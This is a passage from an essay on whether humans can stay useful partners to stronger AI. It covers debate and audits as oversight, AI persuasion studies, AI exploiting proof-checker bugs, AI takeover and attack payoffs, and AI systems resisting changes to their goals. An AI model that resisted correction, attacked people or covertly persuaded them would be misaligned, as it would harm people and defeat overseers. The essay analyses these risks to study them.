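The disappointing results may come from badly designed teams. Turchi and colleagues argue that most designers concentrate on clearer explanations, better interfaces and the right amount of trust, and neglect everything else that determines whether a combination works. They list six things to design for, including the setting, the people's skills and the information each side can get. They want AI that can indicate how uncertain it is and detect when a case lies outside its training.

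The correction model shows how much this last feature could matter. Suppose again that the machine is right in 900 cases out of 1,000 and that the person has the same skill as before, with *c* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.05. This time, the machine marks 200 cases as uncertain:

| Cases | Machine's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 uncertain | 60% | 24 | 6 | +18 |
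| 800 confident | 97.5% | 6 | 39 | −33 |

A person who reviews every answer reduces the number of correct answers by 15. If the same person reviews only the uncertain cases, the number increases by 18, although neither partner's ability has changed.

This is a good reason not to treat the failures of past teams as proof that people have nothing to add. A machine that is right 99 per cent of the time may still be right only half the time in a small group of cases, and a person can help with those if the machine can identify them. But this does not help with mistakes the machine makes confidently, which may be where a second opinion is most valuable.

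Turchi and colleagues developed their six elements from workshops and existing research and present them as a guide for designers. They have not shown that a team built this way beats a strong AI. Chess is the nearest thing to a long trial of the idea. Kasparov had credited the amateurs of 2005 with a better process, and ambitious players spent the next decade refining theirs. Good design kept human partners useful for some years after the machines had become stronger than people, but engines eventually overtook the teams.

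A better team doesn't have to include people, either. MAI-DxO makes language models imitate a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* reports that this raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points. Physicians helped design the system, so it contains their knowledge of how to run a good consultation, but they don't have to take part when it runs. Techniques that improve a process can often be built into the machine, as Turing expected of any technique that becomes routine.

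Information that only the person has can't easily go into the machine. A doctor at the bedside has some, and so does anyone whose preferences are part of the problem. In such cases, design can preserve a human contribution for as long as the person can get facts that the machine can't, however good the machine's reasoning becomes. Better records and sensors would reduce a doctor's advantage more than that of an architect's client, who may not know what she wants until she sees the drawings.

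### Better questions

The other hope is that people will keep framing the questions while machines answer them. Moshkovitz imagines a mathematics that would be "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas, which AI would help them check and carry out. Alpöge's work fits this description quite well, since he had at least the first part of the vision and Claude did much of the rest.

The August attempt also tests the hope, because Claude formulated a problem itself. People set it a question it couldn't answer, and it found a nearby one that it could. Replacing an impossible problem with a possible one is a large part of what Licklider meant by formulating problems, and mathematicians do it often. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the original request, and nobody at the company had framed the question Claude answered.

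This is limited evidence, because the question was an old one with a record for Claude to beat, so it was easy to see that a better figure would interest people. Claude also recommended that a human number theorist validate its findings, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined how they related to earlier work. Inventing a new question and seeing that its answer would matter is harder. In the experiments on open-ended research, the agents did the engineering but fell short on judgement.

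The best-known successes of 2026 were on questions that were already famous, so they don't show that people were needed for framing, or that AI could have framed such questions itself. An AI could have picked the Riemann hypothesis from a list, but a machine that is excellent at proving conjectures may be poor at thinking of good ones.

A question can be good because it leads to other discoveries or because people want the answer. Choosing questions that lead to discoveries is a skill that experience can test, and machines may eventually do it better than people, as they did with chess moves. But if a good question is one whose answer people want, people have something to contribute even when they are worse at predicting where it will lead. For example, a mathematician might rather understand prime numbers than spanning trees, and that preference is not an error that a better machine could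 correct.

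## Whether people can go on setting the goals and judging the results

Many relational proposals are compatible with the view that machines will think better than people but that people should still choose what the thinking is for. In Licklider's division of labour, though, the human partner had authority over the goals, the competence to form good ones, and the ability to tell whether the machine had met them. A person can lose any one of these without losing the others.

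Suppose a town hands its bus service to an AI. The residents still want buses that get elderly people to the clinic, and they can still count the missed appointments. But they have lost their authority over the service, because the contract lets the AI set the timetable and nobody in the town can overrule it.

Now suppose the council can overrule the AI and orders it to make the buses punctual. Late buses start driving past waiting passengers to make up time, and punctuality improves. The council had the power to set the goal and can tell from the records that the AI met it, but it chose a bad goal.

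Finally, suppose the council asks which routes would do the town the most good over the next 20 years. The AI recommends closing half of the existing routes, for reasons nobody on the council can follow. The goal is sensible and the council is free to reject the plan, but it can't tell whether the plan is any good.

An off switch, a veto or a rule that people make the final decision would have protected the council's authority, but none of them would have helped it ask for something better than punctuality or assess the 20-year plan.

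### Trusting a proof that nobody can follow

In mathematics, people can now judge a result without understanding how anyone reached it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 is 17 million lines long. Mathematicians certified it as correct the next day, though someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it all.

They could do so because Alpöge released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking such a proof takes no insight, though finding it may take a great deal, because each step is tiny. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the steps. Anyone who trusts the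 kernel can trust a proof that passes, even if the proof's author is dishonest or far cleverer than they are.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that the community confirmed:

1. **The statement is right.** Lean's shared library, Mathlib, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording.
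2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several checkers accepted it, including some that outsiders had written in other programming languages.

The community used several proof checkers because any one of them might contain a bug. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to, but he had written a checker that comes with a proof that the checker can't accept a false proof, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

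AI even helped with the checking. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that he used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, and that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed Lean's kernel. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat these checks, which matters because Anthropic's AI had also helped to write the proof, and it would be worrying if Sutherland's checks were the only ones.

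People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a correct-looking version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that made the theorem too easy would be worse, since Lean would accept the proof and people might think it settled the original question.

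A theorem can also be so complicated that few people can check its statement. An AI system recently produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that those definitions were right was that the proof had gone through.

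For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to understand one short statement instead of 17 million lines. Wiener insisted that people must be sure of the purpose they give a machine. Here they could be, because mathematicians had spent years agreeing on exact definitions.

### When nobody can state exactly what success means

Doctors and governments usually can't define success so exactly. A doctor might count a treatment as successful if the patient is alive after five years. That is easy to check, but the patient may have spent those years in pain. The doctor could add pain and mobility to the definition, but patients disagree about how much survival is worth how much pain. Ashby's conditions for a good society were also incomplete, since a police state could meet them.

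Even with a good definition, the doctor would have to wait five years for the answer, and then would not know how the same patient would have done on another treatment. Clinical trials compare groups of patients, so they show what works on average, not whether a machine was right about one unusual case. In policy the wait may be longer, and a government has only one country in which to test its choices. Wiener's warning that human criticism may come too late applies to both medicine and policy.

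People who can't check the result might still be able to judge the arguments for it. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The idea is that a flaw is easier to recognise when a capable opponent points it out. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

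Consultancy tends to give poor results. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Debate does somewhat better. When people judged claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), their accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points after a debate and fell by 1.3 after a consultancy.

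Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life. They chose judges so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Each judge picked one of two statements, read the arguments, and picked again:

| Judge | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
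| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Groups of people | Debate and a weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, which is only about 8 points better than the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing. With about 100 judges in an average experiment, even that margin is uncertain. The groups did better, which suggests a jury may be a safer judge than one person.

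The AI judges were more accurate than the people both before and after the debates, but the comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers had deliberately recruited people with false beliefs. AI judges were also more accurate in the COVID-19 study, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1 for people. If accuracy were the only aim, people might soon do best to let an AI do the judging, but they would then have to assess how well it judged.

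Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a weaker judge. One AI proposed an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, another criticised it or agreed with it, and a weaker AI decided whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. It helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judges checked much less once they had a critic, and gained nothing.

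Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the second condition makes sense for people too. A judge who simply believes the more convincing speaker adds nothing. Checking a claim usually takes less skill than making it, but it still takes some, and will take more if the claims get harder. According to Elasky and colleagues, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied four supervision games and found that debate worked best, but that every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

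### Whether people's goals remain their own

People could be excellent judges of whether a machine had met their goals and still be pursuing goals the machine had talked them into. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI can change minds. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

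The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Most of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

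AI seems to have won by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in its conversations also fell, from about 37 to 12.

People can be persuaded and still be independent. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But people in these experiments were bad at inspecting the reasons. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and how much they suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up. They could have been manipulated while thinking they were being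 persuaded.

People may also resist AI less than they resist one another. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they thought it couldn't change its mind, and the AI persuaded them more. This is a problem for bidirectional alignment, in which people are supposed to criticise AI as well as adapt to it.

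Developers can prevent some of the harm. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it, but was much worse at strengthening it when told to use only accurate information. This instruction protects people's beliefs better than their goals, because an AI steering the town toward punctuality could still make a one-sided case using only true statements.

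When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This suggests that one conversation rarely changes what a person wants permanently, but a temporary change may be enough to bring about a lasting commitment, such as a council signing a 20-year contract.

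#### Eight weeks of hints

An AI might also influence people gradually, without seeming to argue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary purposes. After four weeks, they secretly told one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with an AI that argued openly against their view.

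Eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open argument moved it by 0.36. If the question had been on a ballot, the hints would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open argument about 21 in 100. The estimate for the hints is so small that their true effect on votes might be zero.

The hidden instruction had few chances to work. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Passing remarks are probably also weak arguments, since users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many hints and were no more persuaded.

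The users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to go on using it. A company that tried harder might persuade more people but would be easier to catch. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not carried over to the real world.

This result is reassuring about one threat to independence, a company secretly telling its chatbot to push a policy. It is less reassuring about a close partnership, because someone who works out their goals with an AI talks about them all the time and asks for its opinion, which is more like the open argument than the hints. The experiment also looked only for movement in one direction on one issue. Kirk and colleagues worry that years with an AI could change what someone wants in ways nobody planned, and a survey about basic income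 would not pick that up.

### Keeping the skill to judge

A person needs some skill of their own to overrule a machine sensibly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors keep that skill once they get used to AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that may turn into bowel cancer, and AI can flag possible growths on the screen.

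The Hospitalist reports that four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned each colonoscopy to be done with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, according to HMP Global Learning Network. At that rate, doctors would find such a growth in 60 fewer of every 1,000 patients.

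The fall may not all be due to AI. Allowing for chance, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. More importantly, the researchers could not choose at random which doctors got used to AI. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but something else may have changed between the two periods, such as how busy the doctors were or which patients came in. Detection rates also do not show whether the doctors had become less able or just less careful. The researchers, quoted in Scientific American, suggest that people used to AI may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. One of them, Yuichi Mori, says that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

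Because of the random assignment, the Polish doctors were already doing some examinations without AI, and they found fewer growths in those examinations. If the effect is real, some unaided practice isn't enough to prevent it, at least when doctors know they will have AI for other patients.

Losing skill mostly affects people's ability to judge results, but it can also weaken their authority. The hospital is free to switch the AI off, but its doctors would then miss more than they did before the AI arrived. The longer the hospital waits, the more switching it off may harm patients.

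### Authority without superior ability

People often have authority over others who know more than they do. A client decides whether to settle a lawsuit, although the lawyer knows far more law. Voters choose a government without understanding public finance as well as its officials do. They have the right to decide because it is their money, their bodies or their country. By the same reasoning, a machine doesn't gain the right to choose people's goals by thinking better than they do.

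This is a good answer to anyone who argues that authority must pass to whoever is cleverest. But clients and voters don't manage on their rights alone. They also have institutions that help with each of the three things a human partner needs:

- **Authority:** A client can dismiss a lawyer and hire another. Voters can remove a government at the next election, and courts can stop it from acting unlawfully in the meantime.
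- **Forming goals:** Doctors have to explain the options and the risks before a patient agrees to an operation. Rival parties and newspapers give voters arguments that the government would prefer them not to hear.
- **Judging results:** Patients can get a second opinion or sue for negligence. Licensing boards discipline bad doctors, and public auditors examine government accounts.

Other experts do much of the judging. Another surgeon can tell whether a surgeon operated well even when the patient can't. If AI surpassed every human expert, the second opinion would have to come from another AI, and the patient would be in the same position as the judge in a debate. It might help if the two systems came from different companies, because copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Rivalry between experts protects patients and voters only if the experts don't all have the same blind spot or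 interests.

Voters can also judge a government by its results. They don't need to understand monetary policy to notice that prices have doubled. This works when results are visible and the people in charge can't do too much damage before the next election. An AI that did a year of a ministry's work each week would do more than 200 years' worth in a four-year term. Voters would need to review its work far more often, or make it wait for their review.

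Institutions would also have to deal with the companies that build AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everybody had equal access to persuasive AI, its developers could decide which positions it argues for. The public could then have the authority to set goals, while a few people had most of the influence over what those goals were.

Some checks don't require someone as clever as the AI. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so an auditor can look for a change without being able to out-argue the chatbot. Elasky and colleagues propose testing, before anyone relies on an AI critic, whether the critic spots wrong answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.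 Both parts of the test require problems with known answers. A critic that passes on programming problems could still be a poor guide to a 20-year bus plan, for which nobody has the answers.

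## What would keep a stronger partner in the partnership

Audits, vetoes and second opinions protect people only while the AI and whoever runs it continue to abide by them. An AI that needs a town council's help has a reason to accept the council's decision about the buses. If it could do all the thinking alone, something else would have to keep it in the partnership. It might still need people in some other way, gain from trading with them, be bound by law, or care about them because its designers made it that way. People might also try to avoid the problem by joining their brains to machines.

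### The fig and the wasp

Licklider modeled his idea of symbiosis on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism, and they have since tested what sustains this one.

A fig is hollow, with its flowers on the inside. A female wasp carrying pollen crawls in, pollinates the flowers, lays eggs in some of them and dies. In about half of fig species, each flower produces either a seed or a single wasp, so more wasps mean fewer seeds. The young wasps mate inside the fig, and the females carry its pollen to another tree. The arrangement is about 80 million years old.

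Figs and their wasps need each other to reproduce, so neither species can leave, but that doesn't explain why an individual wasp pollinates. In some fig species, pollen sticks to the wasps as they leave the fig. In others, a wasp has to gather the pollen, store it in special pockets and spread it on the flowers, which takes time and energy. A wasp that skipped this work could still lay its eggs.

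Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, tested what happens to a wasp that carries no pollen, using six fig species in Panama. They removed the male flowers from nearly ripe figs so that the wasps emerged without pollen. They then put a single wasp, with or without pollen, into each of many figs on branches bagged to keep other insects out.

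In the four fig species whose wasps must work to pollinate them, wasps without pollen had fewer surviving offspring than wasps with pollen. The trees dropped more of the unpollinated figs, which killed the larvae inside, and fewer wasps developed in the unpollinated figs that remained. Biologists call this a sanction. In the species with the strongest sanctions, a wasp without pollen had about 0.14 per cent as many offspring as one with pollen, and in the one with the weakest it had 67 per cent as many. The two species whose wasps pollinate without effort showed no sanctions.

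Jandér and Herre also looked for cheats in the wild. All 2,151 wasps they caught from the effortless species carried pollen. In the species with the weakest sanctions, about 5 per cent carried none, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the three stricter species. Four species are too few to prove that weak sanctions cause cheating, but the pattern is what we would expect if they did.

A tree can penalise a cheating wasp without recognising it. Jandér and Herre suspect that the tree puts its resources into the figs that yield the most seeds and wasps. People might likewise reward AI systems for good results without understanding how the systems work. But if the tree penalises whole figs, a cheat can escape by sharing a fig with wasps that pollinate. Similarly, people who judged a team of AI agents only by its overall results could miss a harmful agent.

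Other species may also help keep the partnership stable. Pollinating wasps mostly lay their eggs in the fig's inner flowers and leave the outer ones to form seeds. Dunn, Segar and colleagues (2008), in *A Role for Parasites in Stabilising the Fig-Pollinator Mutualism*, attribute this partly to parasites, which can reach young wasps more easily near the outside of the fig.

The comparison with AI is weakest on power. The tree can penalise wasps because their young grow inside it. People have similar power over AI while they control the computers it runs on, but an AI that controlled its own hardware and electricity would be in the tree's position. AI systems also have no long history of evolving alongside people. Engineers can make an AI more cooperative in one update and undo that in the next.

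### How mutualisms end

*Mutualisms in a changing world (2010)* describes three ways a mutualism can break down: a partner may start to exploit the other, switch to a new partner, or learn to manage alone.

Most plants get phosphorus and other nutrients from fungi that live in their roots. In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues reconstructed the history of this partnership from 3,736 plant species. They estimate that plants have abandoned it completely about 25 times. The loss was stable only when the plants had another source of nutrients, such as different fungi, bacteria or trapped insects.

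This suggests that keeping the stronger partner depends on whether it has an alternative, not on how strong it is. For an AI, the alternatives to human help would be other AI systems that could check its work and robots that could maintain its equipment, and companies are trying to build both.

Even partners that need each other to survive may separate under pressure. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* describes bacteria that depended on each other for amino acids. When researchers put them under stress, the exchange broke down, because depending on a partner made it harder to adapt. An AI designed so that it can't work without people might face similar pressure in a war, when waiting for human approval would be the greatest disadvantage.

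A partnership can also decay before either partner leaves it. Clover gets nitrogen from bacteria in its roots, so nitrogen fertiliser makes the bacteria less necessary. In *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026) grew clover seedlings without fertiliser, using soil from Michigan plots that had been fertilised with nitrogen for 33 years to supply the bacteria. The clover's preferred partner was about a third as common in the fertilised plots as in untreated ones, and the bacteria in the fertilised plots more often carried genes that made them poor partners. The seedlings grew less as a result, and the two changes contributed about equally.

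Cheap AI advice could affect human experts as fertiliser affected the bacteria. Fewer people would train as experts, and those who did might get less practice, as the Polish doctors may have. If an AI later needed human judgement, less would be available, and it would be of lower quality.

### Machines that need repairs

Kemeny expected the partnership to last because computers needed people to keep them running. Robots are the obvious threat to that expectation. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. According to *Google unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for factory humanoids* (Daws, 2026), it is meant to help robots handle everyday tools and delicate objects outside the laboratory.

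DeepMind tested a humanoid robot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed. One AI model tracked the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line was moving.

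Sorting brackets is much easier than maintaining a power station. A robot that succeeded at each step 96 per cent of the time would complete a 20-step repair only 44 per cent of the time if any failure ruined the job. The actual rate may be higher because a robot can often try again, but some mistakes break the part.

The previous model's scores show how uneven robot skills can be. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid robot could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screw one in only 36 per cent. DeepMind says the new model's success rates are 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the task. Even if the score for screwing in a bulb doubled, the robot would still fail more than a quarter of the time.

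Kemeny is therefore still right about the machines of 2026, which need people to build the power stations, mine the copper, make the chips and repair the robots. Machines may still need people after many more impressive demonstrations, because a machine that could do 99 of the 100 jobs essential to its survival would need people for the last one. It could stockpile spare parts, but only for the failures it foresaw.

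Governments can also prolong machines' dependence on people, even by accident. *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, a report by The Next Web, notes that Google makes the software but not the robots, and that many suitable robots come from China. The United States had just moved to ban future sales of Chinese-made robots for security reasons. A shortage of robot bodies would keep human hands necessary for longer, however capable the software became.

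But being needed gives workers power only if they can collectively refuse to work. If 10,000 technicians compete for 1,000 jobs, an AI can replace anyone who objects to its plans. It could also hire them through an ordinary company, so they never learned that they were keeping an AI running.

### What trade can and cannot guarantee

An AI that could do every job better than people, repairs included, might still hire them because of what economists call comparative advantage. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but she saves $200 by hiring Betty.

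Now suppose that an hour of machine time can produce research worth $1,000 or make 10 repairs, while a person can make one repair an hour. Each repair the machine makes costs its owner $100 in lost research, so the owner gains by paying a person anything less than that. In general:

highest hourly wage = (repairs per human hour ÷ repairs per machine hour) × value of a machine hour

The person can earn more if the machine gets better at research, because the machine's time becomes more valuable, but can earn less if the machine gets better at repairs. The effect of AI progress on wages therefore depends on which jobs AI improves at fastest.

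This example assumes that machine time is scarce. Suppose instead that anyone can run another copy of the machine for $2 an hour, including the chips, the electricity and the robot. Owners will add copies until an extra hour is worth little more than $2. A repair then takes no time away from research, because the owner can simply run another copy:

| Machine time | Value of an extra hour | Cost of a repair by machine | Most a person can earn in an hour |
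|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce | $1,000 | $100 | $100 |
| Cheap to copy | $2 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

The person still has a comparative advantage in repairs. If the owner pays 15 cents for a repair, both are better off than without the trade. But someone who has to earn $10 an hour for food and rent can't live on 15 cents. In this example, an hour of machine time would have to be worth at least $100 for the person to earn that much. Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that either will gain enough to live on.

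Cheap machines would also make many goods and services cheaper, so a low wage might buy more than it does today. Prices would fall more for things like legal advice than for land and energy, which machines also use.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that copying changes the argument. They think chips or energy, not time, will probably limit what AI can do. If chips are the limit, people can still do well, because they don't need AI chips to survive and the AI can pay them in energy, which it has to spare. If energy is the limit, feeding and heating a worker uses up the resource the AI is short of. They write that its incentive would then be to take the energy and "let humans starve in the dark".

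They also give reasons for hope. People may remain better than machines at an odd assortment of jobs for longer than expected, and an AI trained on human writing might even prefer humans to do some work, though they call this speculative. Spending may also shift towards whatever still takes slow human labour, as it did in the twentieth century, when farming and manufacturing became much more efficient and their shares of the economy shrank. People would benefit from such a shift again only if buyers wanted things that machines couldn't supply almost as well.

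Another weakness of relying on trade to keep a stronger partner in the partnership is that the partner might be able to take what it wants from people instead of buying it.

### Rights for AI

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think the law could make buying more attractive than taking. At present AI systems are property. A company whose AI pursues the wrong goals has every reason to switch it off or change it, and the AI therefore has a reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does:

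| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI would both be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue the other for breaking it. Giving the AI a right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either. People would give something up and get nothing directly in return, so the AI would expect them to withdraw the right.

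Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a successful attack. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines.

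There is evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither study involved a group that could do without the other's work.

Peace and war are both stable outcomes in the model. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade, so mutual suspicion could still lead to war.

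Patience also matters. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That holds only if the discounting is mild. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Partners that make millions of trades a year would discount much less from one trade to the next. But an AI that expected its maker to replace it in six months might have too little time to profit from peace.

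The payoffs also change as AI becomes more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI a right to improve itself, because a sudden gain in power could upset the balance. But companies keep making AI more powerful whatever rights it has. Salib and Goldstein also admit that their proposal would fail if human labour lost its value to AI. AI rights might therefore help two partners avoid a fight while they still need each other, but rights would not replace that mutual need.

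### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could erode human influence step by step, without a sudden leap in ability or a hostile machine, until people lose control of the institutions meant to protect them. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. A government that lives on taxes from workers has a reason to keep those workers healthy and educated. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would lose that reason. If AI also replaced its soldiers and police, nobody would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

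This is a serious problem for Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which relies on courts to enforce contracts fairly. Courts might keep enforcing contracts perfectly while the law came to favour whoever produced the wealth, so that people could still sue but would be entitled to less and less.

Dependence isn't the only reason institutions serve people, though. Governments pay pensions to people who will never work again, because pensioners have votes and relatives and most people think it would be wrong to abandon them. Norway has earned a great deal from oil without neglecting its citizens, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil. Its example suggests that institutions can outlast the need for people's work if they are already strong. It doesn't show that they would also survive losing the need for human officials, soldiers and judges.

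*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption may be wrong, because AI development needs investment, electricity and political permission, and a society where millions had lost their incomes might stop supplying them. But people would have to react while they still had enough influence to make a difference. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think the danger is avoidable, though only with a great deal of research, regulation and international cooperation.

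### Care that survives an upgrade

Even an AI built to care about people, as Hinton proposes, could lose that concern by accident when engineers retrain it or when one system helps to build the next. If each new version had a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's concern for people, the concern would have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving 70 new versions. If each version's chance were 99.9 per cent, the chance of surviving all 70 would be 93 per cent.

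A system that wants to preserve the concern, or the people responsible for that system, would therefore also need a way to check that its successor had the same concern and had not merely learned to show it. The concern would also have to survive competition, since in Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that spend resources on people can lose ground to those that don't. Parents' care for their children has lasted because children who received it were more likely to survive and have children of their own. Caring gives AI systems no similar advantage unless people, or other AI systems, keep choosing the ones that care.

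At present people do some of that choosing. DeepMind released its robot model with a test of hundreds of harmful requests disguised as ordinary ones. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind's general model Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of them, against 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. This shows that developers can strengthen a safeguard between versions when they can measure it. But it is much easier to measure whether a model refuses a bad request than whether it cares about the person making it.

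Stable goals also carry a risk. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which existing AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. That is some evidence that goals can persist, but a system that protects its good goals will also protect its mistaken ones. An AI that cared about people's safety but not their freedom might keep them comfortable and powerless, and resist every attempt to correct it. An AI's makers would want its concern for people to survive upgrades but stay open to correction, and those aims conflict if the AI comes to think its judgement is better than theirs.

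### Joining the machine

Some people would prefer to keep up with AI by connecting it to their brains. As of 2026, brain implants are mainly medical devices that pick up brain signals so that paralysed people can move a cursor or produce words. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University described an implant that let a woman who could no longer speak clearly produce text at 62 words a minute by trying to talk.

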